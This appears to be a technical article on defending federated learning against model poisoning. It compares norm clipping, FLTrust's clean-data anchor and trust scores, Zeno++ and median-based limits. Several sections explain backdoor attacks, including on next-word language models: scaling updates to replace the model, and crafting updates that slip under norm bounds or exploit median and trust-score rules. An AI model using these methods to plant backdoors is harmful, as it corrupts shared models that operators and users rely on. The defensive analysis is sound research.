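# Limiting the size of model updates with a trusted clean dataset: a defence against model poisoning and its limits

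## Shared training, poisoned updates and the idea of a size limit

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner trains a copy of the shared model locally and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, using phone keyboards and photo apps as examples.

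The server never sees the participants' data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. A malicious participant can send an update that ruins the shared model or plants a hidden behaviour in it. One family of defences limits how far any participant can move the model. The server trains its own copy on a small clean dataset that it holds, measures how far that copy moved, and limits every participant's update to that distance. FLTrust is the best-known method of this kind. Earlier work included an attack that relied on the size of its update and a defence that fixed the permitted size in advance.

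### One round of training

At the start of a round the server picks some participants at random (the usual word is clients) and sends them the current model. For present purposes the model is one long vector of numbers, $w_t$. Each client runs ordinary training on its own data, often for several passes, and ends up with slightly different numbers, $w_i$. The difference $g_i = w_i - w_t$ is the client's update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model:

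$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_j |D_j|}\, g_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples that client $i$ holds. This rule is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, still describes it as the most common way of merging updates. Once the updates are merged, the next round begins.

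If all clients count equally, each weight is $1/n$. Equal weights are preferable for security because the server has to rely on each client's own report of how much data it holds, and a malicious client can overstate the amount to gain influence. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defence against backdoors, dropped weighting by data size for this reason.

The theory of distributed training usually assumes that each client's data is a random sample of the whole, or independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients' data is non-IID, since the data on a phone reflects one person's habits. To imitate this, researchers divide a public dataset among simulated clients using random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter, α, controls how uneven the shares are. At a small α, one client may hold nearly all the pictures of ships and another none, while at a large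 α the shares even out. Uneven data makes honest updates differ in direction and length, which complicates defence because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual photographs, whose data the method is meant to include.

### What a malicious client can send

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls a client tampers only with its training data. The attacker might relabel some examples, for instance, and then produce the update by running the prescribed training. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the update itself and can send any vector with the right number of entries. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "model poisoning" and argued that federated learning is vulnerable to such attacks by design, because it lets every participant directly influence the model's weights.

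Attackers also have different goals. Some want to ruin the model's overall accuracy, and this untargeted damage shows up on any ordinary test. Others plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice because the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a chosen feature, the trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, such as a white square that the attacker adds to the corner of an image, from semantic triggers, which occur naturally in the input. In a standard example of a semantic trigger, the poisoned model labels green cars as birds but recognises other cars correctly.

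Researchers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Older papers often call this "backdoor accuracy". Researchers also report accuracy on clean inputs, which a careful attacker tries to preserve because an operator who sees it fall will not deploy the model.

### Scaling an update to defeat the average

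A simple backdoor attack, in which the attacker trains on a mixture of correct and triggered examples and submits the resulting update, fails against FedAvg. With a hundred clients in the round, averaging shrinks the update to a hundredth of its size, and honest training in later rounds soon erases its effect.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this with arithmetic. Let $x$ be the backdoored model that the attacker would like everyone to have. The honest-looking update would be $x - w_t$. The attacker multiplies it by $n$ before sending it, and with equal weights the server computes

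$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big[n(x - w_t) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} g_i\Big] = x + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} g_i$$

The server's division by $n$ cancels the attacker's multiplication. Of the honest clients' work only the last term remains, and this term shrinks as training converges, because honest updates then mostly cancel one another out. The server has in effect installed the attacker's model, hence the name model replacement. (Their version of the averaging rule includes a learning rate on the server's side, which changes the exact factor. It came to 100 in both of their experiments.)

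One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. The other experiment trained a next-word predictor on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users, and the attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single malicious client in a single round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing performance on the main task, but the backdoor then gradually faded. Data poisoning alone had no effect in a single round. With repeated attempts on the Reddit task, 8 malicious clients were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400.

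*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, and describes an attacker who must wait until the model is near convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already partly answered this objection. An attacker cannot choose the round in which it takes part, but operators keep training many models after deployment, so a patient attacker gets further chances. In their tests, a scaling factor well below the one needed for full replacement also gave high backdoor accuracy. The need to wait makes any one attempt less likely to succeed, but does little to reduce the overall risk for an operator with millions of clients.

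The attack leaves an obvious sign, because multiplying a vector by 100 also multiplies its length (the Euclidean norm, written $\|g\|$) by 100, and length is easy to measure. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) boosted their malicious update by the number of participants in much the same way, and found that simple statistics of the weights could expose it. How long the malicious update must be depends on the backdoor. For the Astoria sentence and its variants, scaled by a factor of 80, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured norms from 26.7 to 89.5, with smaller norms for rare trigger words and common endings.

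### A fixed limit on length

The natural response is to cap the length, and Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested the plainest way of doing it. The server fixes a threshold $M$ before training. It then replaces every update $g$ by

$$\frac{g}{\max(1,\ \|g\|/M)}$$

In norm clipping with a size limit of $M = 3$, an update of length 2 passes unchanged, while an update of length 6 shrinks to length 3 and keeps its direction.

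A server could instead discard updates longer than $M$. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows $M$, in which case the choice makes no difference, because the attacker never sends anything longer than $M$. The assumption is reasonable because, in the privacy-preserving variant of federated learning that Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined, the server announces its clipping bound to all participants.

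The informed attacker knows the threshold $M$ and plans to multiply the update by a factor $\beta$, so the backdoored model must lie within a distance of $M/\beta$ from the current model before scaling. The attacker trains on the backdoor, pulls the model back inside that radius whenever training takes it outside, and repeats this several times. Multiplying the resulting update by $\beta$ then brings its size to just within the limit.

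The test used federated EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. Thirty clients took part in each round, and each made five passes over its own data at a learning rate of 0.1. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s in the handwriting of 30 chosen people, around 300 images in all. One malicious client appeared in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all users being malicious. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A threshold of 3, which limits the attacker's update to a norm of 0.1 before scaling, stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, though adding a little random noise to the weights brought the result much closer to that of the lower threshold.

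Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping might be a valid defence against the backdoor attacks then known. But a year earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had combined clipping with noise on the Reddit task and found that the attack still worked once the attacker held 5% of the clients in a round, and that settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy. The 2019 test was easier for the defender. Attackers were rarer, the task was simple, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted digits, so their training kept undoing the attack. The test also predates backdoors that need no scaling.

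Clipping also poses a practical problem, because the server must know an update's length to clip it. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but hides each one. Sun and colleagues left open how a client could efficiently prove that its hidden update is within the limit.

### Why no single number fits

The threshold that worked, 3, was close to the one that failed, 5, and most honest updates had norms under 2. Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing the threshold, and one is hard to devise because the norms of honest updates change.

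Nguyen and colleagues tracked the average norm of honest updates on three datasets and saw it fall in later rounds of training. A threshold that suits the early rounds is therefore loosest, relative to honest updates, near convergence, which is when model replacement works best. A fixed threshold is also hard to set in the early rounds if training starts from an untrained model. *FTA* (2023), a paper that presents a backdoor attack, reports that honest norms fluctuated so much in that phase that its experiments used a bound recomputed from the submitted updates in every round.

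The norms of honest updates also depend on the task. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) measured them on six standard federated tasks, with no attackers present. The paper is about privacy, where clipping limits what a model can reveal about any one user, but its measurements apply equally well here. For each task, the low figure is the smallest value that the 10th percentile of norms reached during training, and the high figure is the largest value that the 90th percentile reached.

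| Task in Andrew and colleagues | Client learning rate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 0.1 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| EMNIST, character recognition | 0.032 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| EMNIST, autoencoder | 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Shakespeare, text prediction | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| Stack Overflow, next-word prediction | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Stack Overflow, logistic regression | 320 | 16 | 135 |

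The threshold of 3 from the 2019 experiment is three and a half times the highest figure for EMNIST character recognition, a close relative of the task in that experiment, so it would let an attacker send updates much larger than that figure. For the logistic regression, it is less than a fifth of the lowest figure, so the server would shrink nearly every honest update. Within the Shakespeare task alone, the highest figure is 14 times the lowest. Andrew and colleagues list the model's architecture, its loss function, the amount of data per device and the client learning rate among the causes of this variation. They add that a schedule of thresholds would be even harder to choose in advance than a single one.

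A badly chosen bound can ruin the model's accuracy or fail to stop the backdoor. On non-IID network traffic from household devices, Nguyen and colleagues found that a fixed bound of 0.5 reduced both the backdoor's success and the model's ordinary accuracy to 0%. With a bound of 10, the backdoor succeeded every time once at least 35% of the attacker's training data was poisoned. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, where clients exchange updates directly without a server, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) found no single bound that worked well among those they tried. At 0.05 the model did not converge. At 0.25 attack success fell from 1 to 0.4 but accuracy suffered badly, and at 0.5 and 1 attack success rose back towards the undefended level. They had more success with two bounds, 0.1 for updates from neighbours and 1 for the client's own updates, which it could trust.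 This brought attack success to 0 with an accuracy of 0.96 after 200 rounds.

A fixed limit can work in some cases. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), on the models behind Google's phone keyboard, describes an English model whose estimated clipping norm stabilised during training, so the engineers could fix it at 5. But they needed the estimate first, and they too report that suitable values vary widely across tasks and models.

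The threshold should therefore follow the honest norms as they change, and an easy way to do this is to compute it from the submitted updates. FLAME clips to the median norm of each round. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) also uses the median, though for privacy rather than security, and applies one round's median to the next. A median follows the downward drift without any tuning, but some of the norms used to compute it come from the clients under suspicion, which is a weakness in a defence. Nguyen and colleagues can justify FLAME's median only while more than half of the clients are honest, and a server that draws a few clients at random cannot be sure of an honest majority in every round.

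With a small clean dataset, the server can measure update size for itself. In each round, it trains the current model on that data, using the clients' settings, and measures the length of the resulting update. This length should rise and fall for much the same reasons as the lengths of honest updates, and no client submits a number used to calculate it.

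## How the trusted data sets the limit

The server's clean dataset is the anchor set (most papers call it the root dataset). In each round, the server computes an update on this set, called the anchor update, $g_0$, and its length, $\|g_0\|$, sets the limit for that round. Depending on the method, the server then shrinks client updates that exceed the limit, discards those that lie too far from $g_0$, or rescales all of them to the anchor update's length, as FLTrust does.

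### Computing the anchor update

In the procedure of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the server trains exactly as a client does. Each participant starts from the current model $w_t$, draws a batch of $b$ examples at random from its own data, and takes a step

$$w \leftarrow w - \beta\, \nabla L(\text{batch};\, w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures the model's error, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient, the vector that points in the direction where the error grows fastest. Moving against the gradient reduces the error, and the learning rate β controls the size of each step. Each client trains on its own data and the server trains on the anchor set, all for the same fixed number of steps. The clients produce the updates $g_1, \dots, g_n$, and the server produces $g_0$. The clients do no extra work, and the server does about as much training as one client.

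The server has to copy the clients' settings because the length of an update depends on them. A client with 600 examples needs 19 batches of 32 for one pass over its data, while a server with 100 examples needs only 4. A server that matched the number of passes would usually produce a shorter update than an honest client and set the limit too low. FLTrust avoids this by fixing the number of steps rather than the number of passes.

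Batch size matters too, because the gradient on a batch is the true gradient plus sampling noise. For a single step, the expected squared length of the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = \beta^2\left(\|\nabla F\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b}\right)$$

where $F$ is the loss over the whole data distribution and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient on a single example. Late in training $\nabla F$ is small and the noise term dominates, so a server that used batches four times as large as the clients' would get an update about half as long as theirs. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, every participant took just one step per round, on 32 examples (64 for CIFAR-10). The limit was therefore the length of a noisy vector and varied somewhat at random from round to round.

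An anchor set that is much too small to train a good model can still give a usable limit. Cao and colleagues tested an anchor set of 100 handwritten digits. A model trained on those digits alone misclassified 21% of test images, while FLTrust, which used them only as a reference for the clients' updates, misclassified 5% when no client attacked.

### Shrinking long updates and stretching short ones

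Anchored clipping replaces each client's update $g_i$ by

$$g_i \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{c\,\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

This is the rule that Sun and colleagues tested, except that $c\,\|g_0\|$ replaces the fixed threshold $M$, so the limit rises and falls with the length of the anchor update $g_0$. The operator chooses the multiple $c$. At $c = 1$, no update may be longer than the anchor update. A larger $c$ allows longer updates from honest clients whose data moves the model further than the anchor set does, but it also allows equally long updates from an attacker.

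Anchored normalisation has no such multiple. It replaces each update by

$$\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

so that every update ends up exactly as long as $g_0$. Neither rule changes an update's direction. At $c = 1$ they treat long updates identically and differ only on short ones.

Suppose $\|g_0\| = 2$ and four clients take part in the round. Three are honest and send updates of length 1.5, 2.5 and 3, while the fourth is malicious and sends one of length 50. The server gives each client a weight of one quarter. The table shows the length of each client's contribution to the mean.

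| Client | Length sent | Plain mean | Clipping, $c = 1$ | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Honest | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Malicious | 50 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rules cut the malicious contribution from 12.5 to 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the attacker had sent an update of length 5,000. Clipping leaves the honest update of length 1.5 unchanged, while normalisation stretches it by a third, to 2. With $c = 1.5$, clipping would leave all three honest updates unchanged and let the attacker contribute 0.75.

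FLTrust normalises updates, so it enlarges small ones as well as shrinking large ones. Cao and colleagues reason that small updates are more likely to come from honest clients, and that enlarging them dilutes the malicious ones. In the example, the malicious client's share of the summed lengths is only slightly lower under normalisation (25%) than under clipping (27%).

The evidence for enlarging short updates is also weak. Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with ParNorm, a variant that shrinks long updates but leaves short ones unchanged. They used the digits again, divided unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. ParNorm's error rate was 0.06 with no attack and under each of five attacks, while FLTrust's was 0.05 or 0.06. The difference was therefore at most one percentage point, on an easy task.

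One drawback of normalisation is that an attacker gets the full allowance whatever the length of its update, so it has no need to boost the update. If the malicious client had sent an update of length 0.5, clipping would have left it with a contribution of 0.125, but normalisation would have raised that to 0.5. An honest client whose data the model already fits well may also send a short update that is mostly noise, which the server then amplifies.

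### Rejecting updates that lie far from the anchor

Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use the clean data to decide which updates to accept at all. (Lai's co-author is not the Cao of FLTrust.) "Byzantine" is the usual word in distributed computing for a machine that may send anything whatever. Their method, part of which they presented in 2018, works with single gradients rather than the result of several training steps. The server accepts a worker's gradient only if

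$$\|g_i - g_0\| \le \xi\, \|g_0\|$$

The server then averages the accepted gradients with its own $g_0$, weighting each by the amount of data used to compute it. If it rejects every worker's gradient, training continues on the clean data alone.

This test limits both the length and the direction of an update. The accepted vectors all lie in a ball of radius $\xi\,\|g_0\|$ centred on the anchor update $g_0$. When $\xi$ is below 1, their lengths are between $1 - \xi$ and $1 + \xi$ times the anchor's, and their angle to it is at most $\arcsin \xi$. A weighted average of vectors in the ball also lies in the ball, so the final update stays within $\xi\,\|g_0\|$ of the anchor even if all the workers are malicious.

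A small ξ limits the damage from an attack but also rejects more honest gradients. Cao and Lai set it to a constant times $|S_0|^{-1/4}$, where $|S_0|$ is the number of clean examples. The sampling error in $g_0$ shrinks faster, as $|S_0|^{-1/2}$, so with enough clean data honest gradients pass with high probability. In a simulated regression with 1,000 clean examples and a constant of 1.5, ξ was 0.2667. An accepted gradient then had to be between 0.73 and 1.27 times the length of $g_0$ and point within about 15 degrees of it.

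With those settings, the server in the earlier example would reject the honest update of length 3 whatever its direction, and would accept the honest updates of length 1.5 and 2.5 only if they pointed within about 6 and 5 degrees of $g_0$, respectively. Cao and Lai could use such a strict test because they drew all the data from one distribution, divided it evenly among 100 workers and fitted a model with only 20 parameters. Federated clients with non-IID data would fail it much more often.

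In that setting, training still converged when 90 of the 100 workers sent reversed gradients, and it did better than training on the clean data alone. With 60 such workers, it reached a target loss in 140 iterations, compared with 300 for the clean data alone. Random vectors sometimes passed the test, so Cao and Lai added a version for operators who can give an upper limit on the number of attackers. From the gradients that pass, this version keeps only those closest to $g_0$, and the number it keeps is the minimum possible number of honest workers. With the limit set at 75 and 60 actual attackers, it did better against random vectors but needed 174 iterations against reversed gradients, because it kept only 25 gradients per round although 40 workers were honest.

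### Testing one gradient at a time

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) rescaled gradients to an anchor's length a year before FLTrust. It addresses asynchronous training, where the server changes the model as soon as any worker's gradient arrives. The server therefore has no group of updates to average or compare, and several gradients in a row may come from the same attacker.

The server keeps a gradient $v$ that it has computed on a batch of clean examples. It rescales each arriving gradient to the length of $v$, which gives $g$, and accepts it if

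$$\gamma\,\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\,\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

Here γ is the learning rate, ρ and ε are settings, and $\langle v, g\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The first term estimates how much the step would lower the loss on the clean data. A prototype called Zeno+ measured that decrease directly, which took too much computation to be practical. If the gradient passes, the server moves the model by $-\gamma g$. Otherwise, it discards the gradient.

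Xie and colleagues included the ρ term as a penalty on long gradients. After rescaling, however, every candidate is as long as $v$, so the penalty is the same for all of them and only the angle θ between $g$ and $v$ affects the outcome:

$$\cos\theta \ \ge\ \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

At the paper's settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1), the threshold is −0.08 when $\|v\| = 1$, so a gradient that points slightly against the clean one still passes. When $\|v\|$ is below about 0.31, the threshold is below −1 and every gradient passes, even one that is exactly reversed. The only remaining protection is then the limit on length, which keeps each step to at most $\gamma\|v\|$. Since $v$ may be up to ten steps old, that limit lags a little behind the model.

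Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and 2,500 clean images. Eight of the workers sent gradients that were reversed and multiplied by ten. Training slowed but still made reasonable progress, and the model did much better than one trained on the clean images alone. Zeno++ filtered out most of the harmful gradients, but it also rejected about half of the honest ones.

### FLTrust's full rule

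Dropping half the honest work is expensive when each client has trained for a whole round. FLTrust instead weights each update by how closely it agrees with the anchor's direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Negative values count as zero, and the result is the trust score:

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

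The server normalises each update to $\bar g_i$ as above, takes the average weighted by trust score, and adds it to the model:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\, g$$

where α is a learning rate on the server's side.

Setting negative scores to zero excludes updates that point against the anchor. It also prevents positive and negative scores from nearly cancelling in the denominator, which could make the weights very large. For example, three honest scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 and a malicious score of −1 add up to 0.1, which would give the four updates weights of 5, 3, 3 and −10. When Cao and colleagues removed this step, the error rate on the unevenly divided digits rose from 0.05 to 0.28 without an attack, and to at least 0.90 under every attack.

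Suppose the honest clients in the example have trust scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the malicious update points away from $g_0$, its score is zero and it contributes nothing. If its score is 0.3, its weight is 0.3/1.8, or one sixth, and its contribution has length 0.33, less than the 0.5 that normalisation alone allows. But if its score is 0.9, its weight is 0.9/2.4 and its contribution rises to 0.75. The trust score therefore reduces the influence of updates that disagree with $g_0$, but increases the attacker's influence if the malicious update resembles $g_0$ more closely than the honest ones do.

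The formula fails if no update has a positive score, because the server would then divide by zero. An implementation has to skip such a round or use $g_0$ instead.

The server leaves the anchor update, $g_0$, out of the average. If it treated $g_0$ as one more client, $g_0$ would have a trust score of 1, the highest possible, because it matches itself perfectly. Cao and colleagues object that the anchor set is small and may differ from the clients' data, so giving its update the top weight would reduce the influence of honest clients too much. The size of the reduction depends on the clients' scores. If ten honest clients each scored 0.1, $g_0$ would have half the total weight.

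They tested this variant on the unevenly divided digits again. With no attack, its error rate was 0.07, against 0.05 for standard FLTrust. Under an attack designed against FLTrust, the variant's error rate was 0.94 and the standard version's was 0.06. The crowding-out argument explains the small loss of accuracy better than the collapse under attack, and the comparison covers only one dataset. Cao and Lai include $g_0$ in their average without trouble, but they reject every gradient far from it.

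A server can use clean data for purposes other than limiting the length of updates. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) uses an auxiliary dataset to give each worker a reputation score, which determines the weight of its gradient. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), the server trains on its own data to correct the merged model, but its clipping threshold is a separate parameter. The server clips the result only after filtering the updates and merging them with a robust form of averaging, as a safeguard for rounds in which most clients are malicious. Clipping after merging would do little to protect a plain average. In the four-client example, it would shorten the mean, but the mean would still point almost exactly where the malicious client wanted.

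### Limits taken from the clients

The server can set the limit without any data of its own by using the submitted updates instead. *FLAME* uses the median norm of all the updates in the round, including those it has already filtered out. For the four clients, the median is 2.75, halfway between 2.5 and 3. The malicious contribution would then be 0.69, not much more than the 0.5 that the anchor allows.

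Adding attackers raises the median but leaves the anchor's limit at 2. If two more malicious clients join with updates of length 50, the median rises to 26.5. If a third joins, it reaches 50, and the median rule no longer limits any of the attackers.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) argues that malicious clients cannot control the median while most clients are honest. The median does then stay within the range of the honest norms, but attackers can move it within that range. If 40% of the clients are malicious and all send very large updates, the median falls at about the 83rd percentile of the honest norms. If they all send very small updates, it falls at about the 17th, and the server shrinks most of the honest updates.

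If each round draws ten clients at random from a large population that is 20% malicious, attackers outnumber honest clients in about one round in 160. At 40%, this happens in one round in six. The 2023 study's own method, ClippedClustering, is less exposed to a single bad round because it takes the median of all the norms since training began. But honest norms tend to fall during training, so this median will tend to be too high a limit near the end.

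In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) set the limit from the clients' own updates. The server takes every update whose norm is above the median and clips it to the minimum norm. Zhang and colleagues reason that a malicious update clipped only to the median may still be longer than many honest ones. In the example, the updates of length 3 and 50 would both shrink to 1.5, and the attacker's contribution would be 0.375, less than under the anchor. The honest update of length 2.5 would keep its full length.

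Zhang and colleagues assume that more than half of the clients are honest, which protects the median but not the minimum. Their minimum covers every client in the round, so one attacker can set it. If the malicious client sent an update of length 0.01 instead of 50, the median would be 2 and the minimum 0.01, and the server would shrink the honest updates of length 2.5 and 3 almost to zero. An attacker who only wanted to slow training could do this in every round it joined. However, the framework has the practical strength of computing the norms while the updates remain encrypted between two servers, which is relevant to clipping updates that no server may see.

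Some methods use the clients' updates to estimate both the direction and the length of a reference update. Ebron, Zhang and Yang (2023) propose one called FedTruth in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*. They consider a clean root dataset impractical in many applications, and object to median clipping because it shrinks the updates of honest clients with unusual data. FedTruth starts from the average of all updates and measures each update's distance from it. It then computes a new average that gives less weight to distant updates, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles, usually within 5 to 40 passes. The final estimate is the new global update.

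One of the weightings Ebron and colleagues suggest makes each update's weight proportional to $1/d_i$. With Euclidean distance, this is the same calculation as Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the others is smallest. If the four updates in the example all pointed the same way, the estimate would start at 14.25 and fall to 7.1, 4.1 and 3.1 in the first three passes. It moves towards the honest clients because they outnumber the attacker. If attackers outnumbered honest clients, it would move towards the attackers instead. They acknowledge that an adversary with over half the clients can dominate the result.

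Centred clipping is easy to confuse with anchored clipping because both measure updates against a reference. *FedSECA* (2024) describes how the server shrinks the difference between an update and a reference vector whenever that difference exceeds a set radius. Each round starts with the previous round's merged update as its reference. That update came from the clients, so if attackers corrupted it, the next round starts from a corrupted reference.

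None of these methods requires collecting clean data, and they may be enough when a majority of clients is reliably honest. They have more difficulty when honest clients also disagree with one another. Ebron and colleagues found that FedTruth still prevented untargeted attacks with four malicious clients out of ten. When they made the clients' data extremely uneven, its accuracy dropped and training slowed, because some honest updates were poor estimates of the true update. FedTruth still did better than every other method in that experiment except FLTrust.

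## What the limit guarantees and what it leaves open

Limiting updates to a multiple of the anchor's length guarantees a maximum distance that malicious clients can move the model in any single round. This guarantee weakens over many rounds, since small movements can add up. A limit on distance also does not determine how the model responds to an input that contains a trigger.

### The bound for one round

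Take a round with $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, and let $\hat g_i$ be client $i$'s update after clipping at $c\,\|g_0\|$. If the server takes a plain mean, the malicious clients' joint contribution satisfies

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \hat g_i\Big\| \ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \|\hat g_i\| \ \le\ \frac{m}{n}\,c\,\|g_0\|$$

The attackers reach this bound only if they all send updates of the maximum allowed length in the same direction. With one malicious client in four, $c = 1$ and $\|g_0\| = 2$, the bound is 0.5, as in the earlier example. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses the same reasoning for the simple case that underlies its analysis of centred clipping.

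The bound limits only what the attackers add to the mean. When an attacker takes over an honest client, the mean also loses that client's honest update, which might have pointed in the opposite direction. The mean can therefore shift by up to twice the bound compared with a round in which all the clients were honest.

The bound rises in proportion to $m$ and, unlike a median-based limit, does not suddenly fail when attackers become the majority. It is $0.4\,c\,\|g_0\|$ at 40% malicious clients and $0.6\,c\,\|g_0\|$ at 60%. *RoFL* (2021), a study of norm bounds in secure federated learning, likewise found that backdoors under a norm bound became more effective as the attacker controlled more clients per round.

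FLTrust has a bound that does not depend on $m$ at all. Its weights, $\varphi_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$, add up to 1, and every normalised update $\bar g_i$ is exactly as long as $g_0$, so the merged update $g$ satisfies

$$\|g\| \ \le\ \sum_{i} \varphi_i\,\|\bar g_i\| \ =\ \|g_0\|$$

Even if every client is malicious, the model moves by at most $\alpha\,\|g_0\|$ in the round, where $\alpha$ is the server's learning rate. The server counts only updates that have a positive cosine with $g_0$, so the merged update never points against $g_0$.

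### How trust scores divide the movement

The cap on FLTrust's merged update leaves open how much of it comes from the attackers. Under equal weights their share is $m/n$, but under trust scores it is their part of the total score. Suppose a round has eight honest clients whose updates have a cosine of 0.1 with $g_0$, and two malicious clients whose updates have a cosine of 0.3. The malicious share of the weight is

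$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{8 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.6}{1.4} \approx 0.43$$

Equal weights would give the attackers a share of 0.2, so the trust scores have more than doubled their influence. If the malicious cosine were 0.03 instead, the attackers' share would fall to 0.07.

An honest cosine of 0.1 may look too low to be realistic, but sampling noise alone can produce it. If two honest participants have the same true gradient $\nabla F$ and independent noise from batches of size $b$, the cosine between their single-step updates is roughly

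$$\frac{\|\nabla F\|^2}{\|\nabla F\|^2 + \sigma^2/b}$$

The cosine between two honest updates is about 0.1 when the noise term is nine times the squared length of the true gradient. The true gradient shrinks as training converges, which lowers the cosine, and non-IID data lowers it further. A small cosine can still be informative, because two random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine of only about ±0.001.

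The attackers can also move the model more than their share of the weight suggests, because honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel, while clients under one attacker's control can all send the same vector. If the eight honest updates also have a cosine of 0.1 with one another, their normalised sum has length $\sqrt{8 + 56 \times 0.1}\,\|g_0\|$, or about $3.7\,\|g_0\|$. After weighting, the honest clients contribute a vector of length $0.26\,\|g_0\|$ and the two attackers contribute one of length $0.43\,\|g_0\|$. With equal weights, these lengths would be $0.37\,\|g_0\|$ and $0.2\,\|g_0\|$.

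### Small contributions over many rounds

Suppose a malicious client moves the model by 0.5 in every round, always in the same direction, and honest training undoes none of it. After 100 rounds, the client has moved the model by 50. In the earlier four-client example, the same attacker moved an undefended model by 12.5 in one round. With clipping, the attacker needs 25 rounds to move the model that far, but clipping does not limit how far it can move the model in total.

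The delay is useful when the server picks clients at random from a large population, because the attackers must then be picked many times. If 1% of the population is malicious and $\|g_0\| = 2$, the attackers can contribute an average of at most 0.02 per round at $c = 1$, so they need at least 2,500 rounds on average to contribute a total of 50.

The total also depends on the direction of each contribution. A hundred contributions of 0.5 in unrelated directions would typically add up to only about 5, because they mostly cancel. An attacker who pursues the same backdoor throughout has reason to push in the same direction each time, so a defender should plan for the worst case, in which every contribution points the same way and none of them cancel.

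Honest training may pull the model back. If an attacker adds a displacement of 0.5 each round and honest training removes 5% of the accumulated total, the displacement levels off at 0.5/0.05, or 10. But honest training can only correct what honest data covers, so the rate of recovery may be close to zero for a trigger that never appears in that data. The experiment by Sun and colleagues didn't test this case, because its targeted digits did appear in honest data. They also suggested that an attacker who can take part in many rounds might have better strategies under a norm bound than the one they tested.

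A shrinking anchor update also helps limit the attacker's total contribution. If $\|g_0\|$ fell by 2% per round, contributions that started at 0.5 could never add up to more than 25. With small batches, however, sampling noise stops $\|g_0\|$ from falling to zero, so the limit on each round's contribution eventually levels off and the total the attacker can contribute keeps growing.

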